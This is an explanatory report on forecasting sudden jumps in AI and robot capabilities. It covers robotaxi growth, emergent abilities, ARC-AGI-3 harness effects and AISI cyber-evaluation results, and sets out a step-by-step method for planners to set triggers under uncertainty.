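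Google's project, now called Waymo, survived and leads the American market, but it still has trouble with rare situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. At some of them the software requested human confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that waiting cars blocked intersections. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept entering construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

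Waymo has nevertheless grown fast, from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 earlier in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. At that rate, rides doubled roughly every seven months. Over the same period, Waymo expanded from a few metropolitan areas to 15.

More recent data from California show slower growth. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months. Weekly rides in September were only 8% above their previous peak in April, although Waymo had stopped freeway rides for more than two months in between. A lack of cars was not the problem, since Waymo's cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides,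 and drove 48% of the distance without a passenger.

Waymo's main rivals are Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla had 42 driverless vehicles on Texas's register in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and 1,507 on 17 November, when Waymo had 1,321. That is a doubling every five weeks, but like the humanoid trend it starts from a tiny number, and a registered car may not be carrying passengers. Tesla claims 10 million autonomous miles, while Waymo has driven more than 200 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

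### Brooks's ten-year rule

Brooks, whose companies have made robot vacuum cleaners and factory robots, gave a general explanation for such delays in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*. He wrote that a robot technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after its first laboratory demonstrations before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each additional nine of reliability, such as 99.99%.

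His reason is that a robot in a demonstration is surrounded by a team who want it to succeed, while a customer's robot has to work alone. Some faults also appear only after long use. In a few of Agility's humanoids, a circuit board in the leg slowly bent until, after thousands of steps, crouching disconnected a cable and the robot fell over. The cable reconnected when the robot stood up.

Brooks's rule also describes exponential improvement, but at a slow rate. If failures fall from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 over ten years, the failure rate halves about every three years. If the rule holds for the household tasks that Physical Intelligence's robots managed in December 2025, nobody should expect a cheap robot to succeed at them 99.9% of the time before about 2035.

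Self-driving cars fit the rule reasonably well, since about ten years passed between the impressive demonstrations of the mid-2010s and Waymo's present service. But the rule is unclear about which demonstration to count from, and choosing another could shift the answer by years. It also requires a level of reliability that some jobs may not need, since a robot that drops one towel in a hundred could still be worth buying.

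### His scorecard

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. Most give the earliest year he thought something could happen.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points in one city | 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this in San Francisco |
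| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | None by January 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Not yet |

Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well and had been slightly too optimistic overall. This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early. Writing "no earlier than 2040" in every row would have produced an even better record but told readers less.

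The prediction in the second row failed, or nearly did. Brooks conceded in January 2025 that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date. He declined to count it as driverless because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. One commenter in calvinfo's Hacker News thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, called this rules lawyering and argued that cars needing so little human help should still count as self-driving.

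Waymo's cars in California appear to need remote help far less often than Brooks suggested. He wrote that remote staff were believed to step in every few miles, but in the third quarter of 2026 Waymo reported 161,824 stops for remote assistance over 33.3 million miles, or one every 206 miles. The count may leave out advice that staff gave to moving cars, but it would have to miss nearly all interventions for Brooks's figure to be right. His argument about cost is stronger, because the rate of stops per mile did not improve between the second and third quarters. Waymo therefore needs more remote help as its cars drive more miles.

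### Whether Waymo's growth supports him

Waymo's history supports Brooks's view that robots take a long time to get started, but also his critics' view that they can then spread quickly. In January 2026 Waymo operated in five cities and promised five more within the year. Brooks noted that it would then have to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50 cities before his date of 2028. Waymo instead tripled to 15 areas, so it would now need to expand only 3.3 times. His prediction will probably still hold, since some of those areas may not contain one of the 100 biggest cities, but by a smaller margin than he expected.

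He was also too dismissive of Tesla, writing in the same review that its planned taxi without a steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". According to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026), the public could order rides in the taxi in parts of Austin that September, though the service is small and federal regulators opened an investigation a day after its launch.

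How quickly driverless taxis spread depends on which growth rate lasts. A service that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in about two years, while one that grows by 50% a year takes nearly six. The slower rate is more recent, but it comes from only one state, in a year when Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months. If humanoid robots follow the same path, a planner could see ten years of demonstrations and broken promises, then tenfold growth in two years.

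### Robots that build robots

Robot production could grow much faster if robots did the work of making more robots. Humanoid output can double every six months today because it uses a tiny share of the world's factories, metals and machine tools. Once it used a large share, it could grow only as fast as industry as a whole, unless robots also built the mines, power stations and factories.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation labels a rough note, estimates how fast such a system could grow. It assumes today's physical technology, plus cheap AI that can control robots as well as people control their bodies. In one estimate, a manufacturing sector that made only more of itself would double in roughly two years, because the machines and buildings of US manufacturing are worth about twice the value the sector adds in a year. Forethought shortens this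 to a year or less by assuming that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories quickly costs more than renting existing ones, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

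Growth would also speed up if robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after production doubles several times, and Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, robots would multiply a thousandfold in about two to six years, compared with ten years if the growth rate stayed constant.

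These figures hold only if robots can do every physical job in the chain, from mining to machining reducers. If people still had to do one essential step, or one kind of factory remained slow to build, that would limit how fast the robot stock could grow. The productivity gain from AI management is a guess, and without it the first estimate stays at two years. Forethought gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and "a few years" in another. For comparison, it reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

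Denain and Rivière left the feedback loop of robots building robots out of their estimates because it can begin only after manufacturers have put many capable robots to work. In their scenario that would take until about 2030, so the loop would matter much more in the decade after that.

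## Why does steady improvement produce sudden capability jumps?

Steady improvement produces sudden jumps for four reasons. In many jobs, the work is useless unless nearly every step is right, and many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. A new training method, or better software around a model, can add a lot of ability at once. Companies also release models only every few months, so outsiders see continuous progress as a series of jumps.

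### A job of 100 steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single failure spoils it. If each step fails with probability e, independently of the others, the whole job succeeds with probability

P = (1 − e)^100

The table shows the effect of repeatedly halving the error rate, e. Its last column gives the length of job that the system would complete half the time, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.69/e.

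| Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step job | Job length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

A rise in accuracy per step from 96% to 99.75% would look like a plateau on most charts, but it takes the job from almost always failing to usually succeeding. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that the length of the tasks a model can complete may grow exponentially even while its gains in step accuracy shrink.

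If the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, a job's success rate rises fastest when the job averages one error. A 100-step job reaches that point at an error rate of 1%, and a 1,000-step job reaches it 3.3 halvings later, at 0.1%. Steady improvement therefore makes longer jobs feasible one after another, each within a fairly short time.

To go from 10% to 90% success, the error rate still has to halve about four and a half times, which takes 18 months if it halves every four months. The steepest part of the rise, from 13% to 61%, takes eight months. A manager who tries the system once a year could find it useless one year and right more than half the time the next.

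Real errors are rarely independent. In the extreme case, the 4% of steps that fail could all belong to 4% of jobs, and the other 96% would succeed. The opposite can happen if an early mistake makes later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that language models' step accuracy changes over a long task, and that models may correct their own mistakes.

Error correction can cause a jump even if a system makes as many errors as before. A system that makes errors in 4% of steps but notices and repairs three quarters of them has an effective error rate of 1%, so it completes 37% of 100-step jobs instead of 2%. If it repairs nine tenths, it completes 67%.

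How reliable a system must be depends on the job. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, for which only the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter, with scientific discovery, where even a low success rate could be transformative. A steadily improving system could therefore become useful to a laboratory years before an airline could use it.

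### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concluded that such abilities could not be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored answers. Addition was one of their examples. According to Quanta Magazine, larger models got more of the digits right, so the improvement looked gradual when scored by correct digits instead of whole answers.

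Suppose the answer has ten digits, and a model's chance of getting each one right doesn't depend on the others. As its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, its share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. At 99% per digit, 90% of its answers are fully correct. The calculation is the same as in the 100-step example.

Sparse data can add to the impression of a jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that with only five models spread over a huge range of sizes, a smooth but steep S-curve looks like a break.

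Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Later work suggests this was too strong. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two sets of multiple-choice exams at many stages of training. It scored them on accuracy and on two smoother measures, the probability a model gave to the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities. All three began to improve only after the model's loss, its error at predicting text, fell below a certain level.

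*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also found jumps that remained with a smoother measure. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that the choice of metric or the mixture of tasks partly explains many reported jumps, but that some reflect real transitions in the model.

Even a jump that comes entirely from all-or-nothing scoring can matter to a user. An account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless for a bank transfer. Snell and colleagues make a similar point about policy, where the outcome that matters may itself be all-or-nothing. Partial-credit scores are often better for forecasting progress, but whole-task scores are better for deciding whether to use the system.

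### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers have since predicted some of these abilities. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* condensed models' results on many benchmarks into a few general measures of ability, then used those measures to accurately forecast performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. The forecasts often used only models that did slightly better than chance.

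Snell and colleagues tried a harder case, in which every available model still performed at chance. They fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of practice data. More practice made the ability appear in weaker models, following the formula

E = k · (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of practice examples, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. They then reduced D to the few examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gave a prediction for a future model without special practice.

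On four standard benchmarks, the prediction came close to the point where the ability actually appeared, and in some cases it worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a fourfold increase gives about seven months' warning. The test was also retrospective, since larger models had already acquired all four abilities.

Chance affects training, so the precise date when an ability will appear is harder to predict. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the point in training at which an ability appears varies randomly between runs that differ only in their starting values, even though the loss falls smoothly throughout.

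Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when small models would gain an ability by looking inside them. Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting values, and watched for a component that lets a model look back at the previous word or symbol. Models need this component before they can learn to continue a repeated pattern. The order in which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained that ability (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect). It typically gave warning about 15% of the training run before the ability appeared.

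Howe then designed a test in which the component was useful but the ability could not develop. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter combination of signs gave none. The method works only if researchers already know what precedes an ability, and nobody has a list of these precursors for the abilities of leading models.

Forecasts for large commercial models remain less reliable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that test accuracy often follows simple formulas under controlled conditions but frequently departs from them under realistic ones. Smoother metrics help, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), but don't solve the problem.

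### From 0.50% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how a player's number of actions compares with a human baseline, not just on the share of games solved. When the test launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to the revised launch paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

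ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs and controls what it can remember. The Standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

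| Comparison | Scores | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March and Astra in September, Standard harness | 0.50% and 62.7% | The model |
| Astra on two harnesses, high reasoning effort | 54.8% and 99.9% | The harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on two harnesses, public games | 13.3% and 38.3% | The harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, as widely reported | 7.8% and 99.9% | The model and the harness |

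The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is good evidence that models improved, because every company's model used the same minimal software. The scores don't indicate whether the improvement came from a new training method or more of an old one.

ARC Prize observed that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more actions than people even in games they could solve. Astra, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This efficiency helps to explain how scores can rise so fast, because a small gain in the ability to work out rules can turn a near-zero score on a game into a high one.

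The gap between the two harnesses shows how much Astra's performance depends on memory. It doesn't measure progress over time, since the model is the same in both. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra still scored 96.7%, more than it scored on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. The benchmark's official software discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings already used in ChatGPT raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with the finding. A company can therefore cause a jump by changing the software around a model, without training a new one.

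The last comparison in the table mixes the two effects. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how widely that comparison spread, including in TNW's own coverage. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which real situations often lack.

New training methods can also change the pace of progress for longer than one release, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024.

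### Steps between releases

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, announced two months later, averaged 22 steps and completed all 32 in 3 of its 10 attempts.

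The ability seems to appear from nothing if we count only completed attacks, but the average share of steps completed rose from 50% to 69%. If, as in the 100-step calculation, all steps were equally hard and each attempt ended at its first failure, those averages would correspond to error rates of roughly 4.7% and 2.4% per step. Halving the error rate could therefore account for the difference. The same assumptions predict that 22% and 46% of attempts would be completed, more than either model achieved, so some steps were probably harder than others.

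Models improve inside a company between releases, but outsiders can measure only the released models. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a company releases a model every six months, each release can manage tasks 2.8 times as long as the last. With yearly releases, the factor is eight. Users see no change for months and then a large one, even if progress inside the company was smooth.

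AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI noted that large changes can happen without a new model release.

Infrequent releases may not explain the whole step. In February, AISI estimated from a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were both well above that trend, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of faster growth. The simulations also don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

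### How often technologies break from their trends

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, looked for sudden breaks in 38 technological trends. It measured each break by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 units a year and suddenly gained 200, the jump counted as 100 years of progress.

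Twelve of the trends, or 32%, had at least one clear break of a century or more. The true rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends where they expected breaks. Neither of the two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition errors up to 2012, had a break of even ten years, though the image data covered only a couple of years.

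This is less reassuring about AI than it seems. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or more than 100,000-fold growth. A model that arrived two years ahead of the trend could disrupt most plans without counting as a break under the study's definition.

The size of a jump also depends on what is measured and on the trend the observer expected. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the first transatlantic telegraph, which took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship was faster for messages over about 1,400 words. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing faster than that, as seems likely from the data.

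Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change at the same time as a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should expect faster progress afterwards.

### Which jumps could have been forecast

Some of the historical breaks were predictable because progress had been steady but had no effect on the record until it passed a threshold. Aircraft became faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one crossed without stopping in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets could also have forecast the 1957 jump in the speed of delivering weapons across the Atlantic, because a ballistic missile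 has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all.

In the AI equivalent, the 100-step job, a forecaster who knows the error rate per step, how fast it is falling and how often errors are repaired can estimate when the whole job will become practical. A forecaster could similarly have inferred from AISI's count of completed steps that a full completion was getting close, but not that it would come within two months. Partial credit gives similar warning of jumps caused by scoring, except where a model does no better than chance until it passes some level of training.

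Forecasters had less evidence to work with on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's July experiment, published five weeks before Astra's scores, showed that better memory could raise results greatly. But the best score in March was 0.50%, so there was almost no trend to extend. New methods are the hardest to foresee, and nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, and they relied on physics that scientists had only recently discovered.

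## How can planners prepare for sudden capability jumps?

Planners can prepare by deciding which AI capability would force them to change, working out how long the change would take, and starting while AI systems are still well short of that capability. Nobody can predict exactly when a jump will come, so a plan has to work across a wide range of dates. The four steps below suit a government department, a firm or a school system. AI developers use a similar method for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI had to act on it in 2026.

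### Step one: forecast a range

A forecast is of little use without an estimate of its likely error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for technologies whose costs fall exponentially. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the next change starts from the worse level. The typical error E of a forecast, measured in logarithms, follows from

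E² = K² · (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has used, and K is the standard deviation of those changes. Future shocks contribute the τ inside the last bracket. The τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. The fraction in the middle allows for uncertainty about K and matters only for short records.

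To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond used only data from before each forecast date to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, up to 20 years ahead. Across more than 6,000 forecasts, the errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which the simple version of the formula ignores. Allowing for this raises the typical error it predicts by about 40%.

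Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest case, halved about every ten months, but the yearly changes varied by almost as much as their average. METR's time horizons have grown faster still, by about two doublings a year since 2019. If they follow the same pattern as the 53 technologies, K is about 1.5 doublings. With seven yearly changes on record, the formula then gives these errors:

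| Years ahead | Expected doublings | Typical error (doublings) | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.6 | 24 |

A four-year forecast of 256-fold growth therefore has a typical range of about 11-fold to 6,000-fold. These figures are rough, because Farmer and Lafond studied costs and none of their technologies improved this quickly. But AI progress has been at least as uneven as the table assumes. The longest time horizon was about 4 minutes in both March 2023 and March 2024, then doubled nearly four times in each of the next two years. Genewein and colleagues warn that, with exponential growth and this much uncertainty, the median forecast may not be very informative for decision-makers.

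Waiting for a clearer forecast may not help either. In Li and colleagues' model of accelerating AI research, the percentage uncertainty in the time left before the explosion does not shrink as the explosion gets closer. An estimate that is uncertain by 50% with two years left is still uncertain by 50% with two months left.

### Weighting several curves

Averaging several extrapolations of the same record gives planners little protection against forecasting errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. When one method overestimated progress, the other usually did too, by a similar amount. Planners need curves that differ in their assumptions about what drives progress.

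Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four such futures in the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and they consider all four plausible. Progress could stall at about today's level, slow down, continue or accelerate. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the same four scenarios, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, gives some idea of what these futures mean in terms of task length. If progress slows, AI systems can still do software and similar work that would take an experienced person days. If progress continues, they can do tasks that would take that person a month or longer, and if it takes off, they can pursue goals over any length of time. The office deliberately gives no likelihoods, so planners have to estimate their own.

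The next table shows how a planner might do this. It starts from Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon in April 2026, treating "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16, and estimates when AI systems will succeed at one-month tasks (167 working hours) half the time. The weights are invented for illustration.

| Curve | Weight | One-month tasks after | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration: doubling takes 4 months, then 10% less each time | 15% | 12 months | 6,600 hours |
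| Recent pace: doubling every 4 months | 35% | 14 months | 1,000 hours |
| Older pace: doubling every 7 months | 25% | 24 months | 170 hours |
| Slowdown: doubling every 12 months | 15% | 41 months | 64 hours |
| Stall | 10% | Never | 16 hours |

These weights give a 75% chance of one-month tasks by April 2028, though the seven-month curve only just reaches that length by then. Moving 20 percentage points of weight from the recent pace to the slowdown reduces the chance to 55%. Combining probabilities in this way is safer than averaging the time horizons, because a single fast curve can dominate the average. The weighted average after two years is 1,400 hours, higher than on four of the five curves, and about 70% of it comes from the acceleration curve, which has a weight of 15%.

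Recent evidence is mixed on how fast AI will improve. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing power, which would justify giving more weight to the seven-month curve. However, researchers using data up to April 2026 had forecast that AI systems answering without written reasoning would pass a time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model OpenAI released in September 2026 probably has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly all the test tasks, but even its lower bound of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

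### Step two: compare lead time with doubling time

The lead time is the time between deciding on a response and having it in place. During a lead time L, a capability that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). To be ready in time, the planner has to start when the capability reaches

trigger = target / 2^(L/D)

Suppose a government department needs 24 months to arrange new rules, budgets and training, and wants them in place before AI systems can complete one-month tasks.

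| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | Trigger | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 64-fold | 2.6 hours | By August 2025 (GPT-5, 3.6 hours) |
| 7 months | 11-fold | 15.5 hours | Around April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours) |
| 12 months | 4-fold | 42 hours | Unknown, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable |

If the department starts in December 2026, it will finish in December 2028. On the four-month curve, AI systems can do the tasks by about May 2027, so the department is a year and a half late. On the seven-month curve it is about nine months late, and on the twelve-month curve it is eight months early. A 2.6-hour trigger is only six doublings from the target, which takes two years at four months per doubling, though it may look absurdly early to a manager who has just watched an AI system fail at a day's work.

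A faster response raises the trigger, which doubles for every D months cut from the lead time. If the department could respond in 12 months instead of 24, the trigger would rise from 2.6 to 21 hours on the four-month curve and from 15.5 to 51 hours on the seven-month curve. Plans that depend on robots have a further safeguard because factories also need time to build the machines.

### Choosing the success rate

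METR can estimate the 50% success point most precisely, but few planners have a reason to choose it. A payroll office cannot use a system that gets half its payments wrong. At 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, which passes the 2.6-hour trigger but neither of the others. Requiring 80% instead of 50% delays the arrival of one-month tasks by about nine months on the four-month curve and 17 months on the seven-month curve. The delay could be longer if reliability improves more slowly on real work than on METR's tasks, as OpenAI's internal data suggest.

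For someone defending a computer network, a 50% success rate may be far too high a threshold, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. Fitting METR's curve to Claude Mythos Preview's two time horizons gives it about a 12% chance of completing a one-month task. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72%. The exact figure is unreliable because this extends the curve well beyond the tasks METR has measured. Even so, a department might need a much earlier trigger for defending against AI than for using it.

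The choice of target matters as much as the success rate. "Human-level AI" is a poor target because people disagree about what it means, and the Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to fixate on it. A school system could ask when an AI system will be able to produce a term's coursework that experienced teachers would pass. A firm could ask when one will be able to complete the kind of project it now sells by the month.

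### Step three: choose actions

Planners call a situation deeply uncertain when they cannot agree on the probabilities or even list all the possible outcomes. One response is to look for actions that work acceptably in many futures instead of the best action for the most likely one. The Government Office for Science recommends testing a policy against each of its scenarios, noting where the policy fails, and identifying actions that help in more than one scenario. It also recommends backcasting, which means choosing a desired future and working backwards to find the steps that lead there.

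Some preparations are worthwhile however fast AI improves. A department that keeps good backups and fixes known security flaws will benefit even if AI progress stalls. A school that tests pupils partly through supervised work can trust its grades more, whether pupils get help at home from AI or from their parents.

Other actions shorten the lead time. A department can draft emergency rules, agree with suppliers on contracts it can activate later, and decide who may release funds. These steps don't commit the department to large-scale changes, but they may remove months of negotiation from its response.

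When planners make larger commitments, they can favour ones that are reversible. A firm that expects AI to replace some of its office work could rent out space on a short lease instead of selling its building. Stopping junior recruitment is much harder to undo, because the firm will lack experienced people several years later. In one scenario from the Government Office for Science, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors and shortages follow as experienced professionals leave.

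The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, used the scenarios to look for weak points in its strategies, and checked its versions of the scenarios with clinicians, regulators and AI companies. But it assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios in which progress continues or takes off. Those can help planners find where change might overwhelm hospitals, but not which investments would be wasted if progress slowed.

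### The cost of a jump that doesn't come

Suppose full preparation costs £2 million and an unprepared department would lose £10 million in a jump. The department could instead spend £0.5 million now to cut its lead time to 12 months, and the other £1.5 million only when a trigger is met. The table gives the total cost of each plan in millions of pounds, assuming any jump is more than two years away.

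| Plan | No jump | Jump with at least 12 months' warning | Jump with less warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Prepare in stages | 0.5 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Prepare fully now | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Full preparation is better than doing nothing if the chance of a jump is above 20%. A department could therefore be right to prepare for a jump that will probably not happen, and a few years without one would not show that it had wasted the money.

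Preparing in stages saves £1.5 million if no jump comes but loses an extra £8.5 million if one comes with too little warning. It is cheaper on average only if no jump is almost six times as likely as a jump with too little warning. A planner who puts the chance of acceleration at 15% may therefore prefer to prepare fully. A planner who doesn't trust the probabilities and only wants to avoid the worst outcomes may also prefer full preparation, since it never costs more than £2 million.

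Responding to a false alarm has drawbacks beyond the money spent. If a school system rewrites its curriculum for a jump that does not come, a year group of pupils bears the consequences. Repeated false alarms also make staff less willing to respond to the next warning. These are reasons to keep early responses small and reversible, but not to postpone them until the evidence is conclusive.

### Step four: set triggers and test often

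A trigger is a measured level, fixed in advance, at which a planned response begins. For each trigger, the planner should specify the test, the score, the person who must act and the action. If reaching the level leads only to a meeting about what to do, the planner should include the time needed to decide in the lead time. The planner should also express the expected pace as a doubling time, which people judge more accurately than a percentage.

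The trigger should be set lower to allow for growth between tests. If a department tests every I months, the capability may have crossed the trigger just after the last test, so the calculation has to use L + I instead of L. On the seven-month curve, testing every three months lowers the trigger from 15.5 to 11.5 hours. If a capability doubles every four months, it could grow eightfold between yearly tests, but only about 40% between tests two months apart.

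Planners also need a margin for measurement error. When METR changed its test tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The uncertainty in a single estimate can be even larger, as it was for GPT-5. Allowing for an error of a factor of two lowers the trigger again, from 11.5 to 5.8 hours. Leading models passed that level in December 2025, about four months before they passed the original trigger.

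METR warns that it may take some time to measure a new model, or may skip it entirely, but a firm can run its own trial. It can give the model 40 finished projects from its files with the answers removed, then ask the staff who normally check such work to grade the results. In most trials this small, a model whose true success rate is 50% will score anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The firm could therefore respond to one high score with a cheap, reversible action and repeat the trial before doing anything drastic.

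Planners should decide in advance what to do if a test becomes too easy to measure further progress. When this happened to METR's tasks in May 2026, a department waiting for a reading of 42 hours before acting might have waited indefinitely. The safe rule is to treat the trigger as reached once the best systems solve nearly every task. Planners can also track developments that should come before a jump, such as faster growth in computing power or in the share of AI research that AI systems do themselves. Genewein and colleagues call such tracking a relatively modest measure that could bring disproportionate benefits.

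The International AI Safety Report found that evaluations before release do not always predict how a system behaves in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. Planners should therefore run an extra test when they get a new model or make major changes to the software around it, and follow a good score with a limited trial in ordinary work.

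### From High to Critical in seven months

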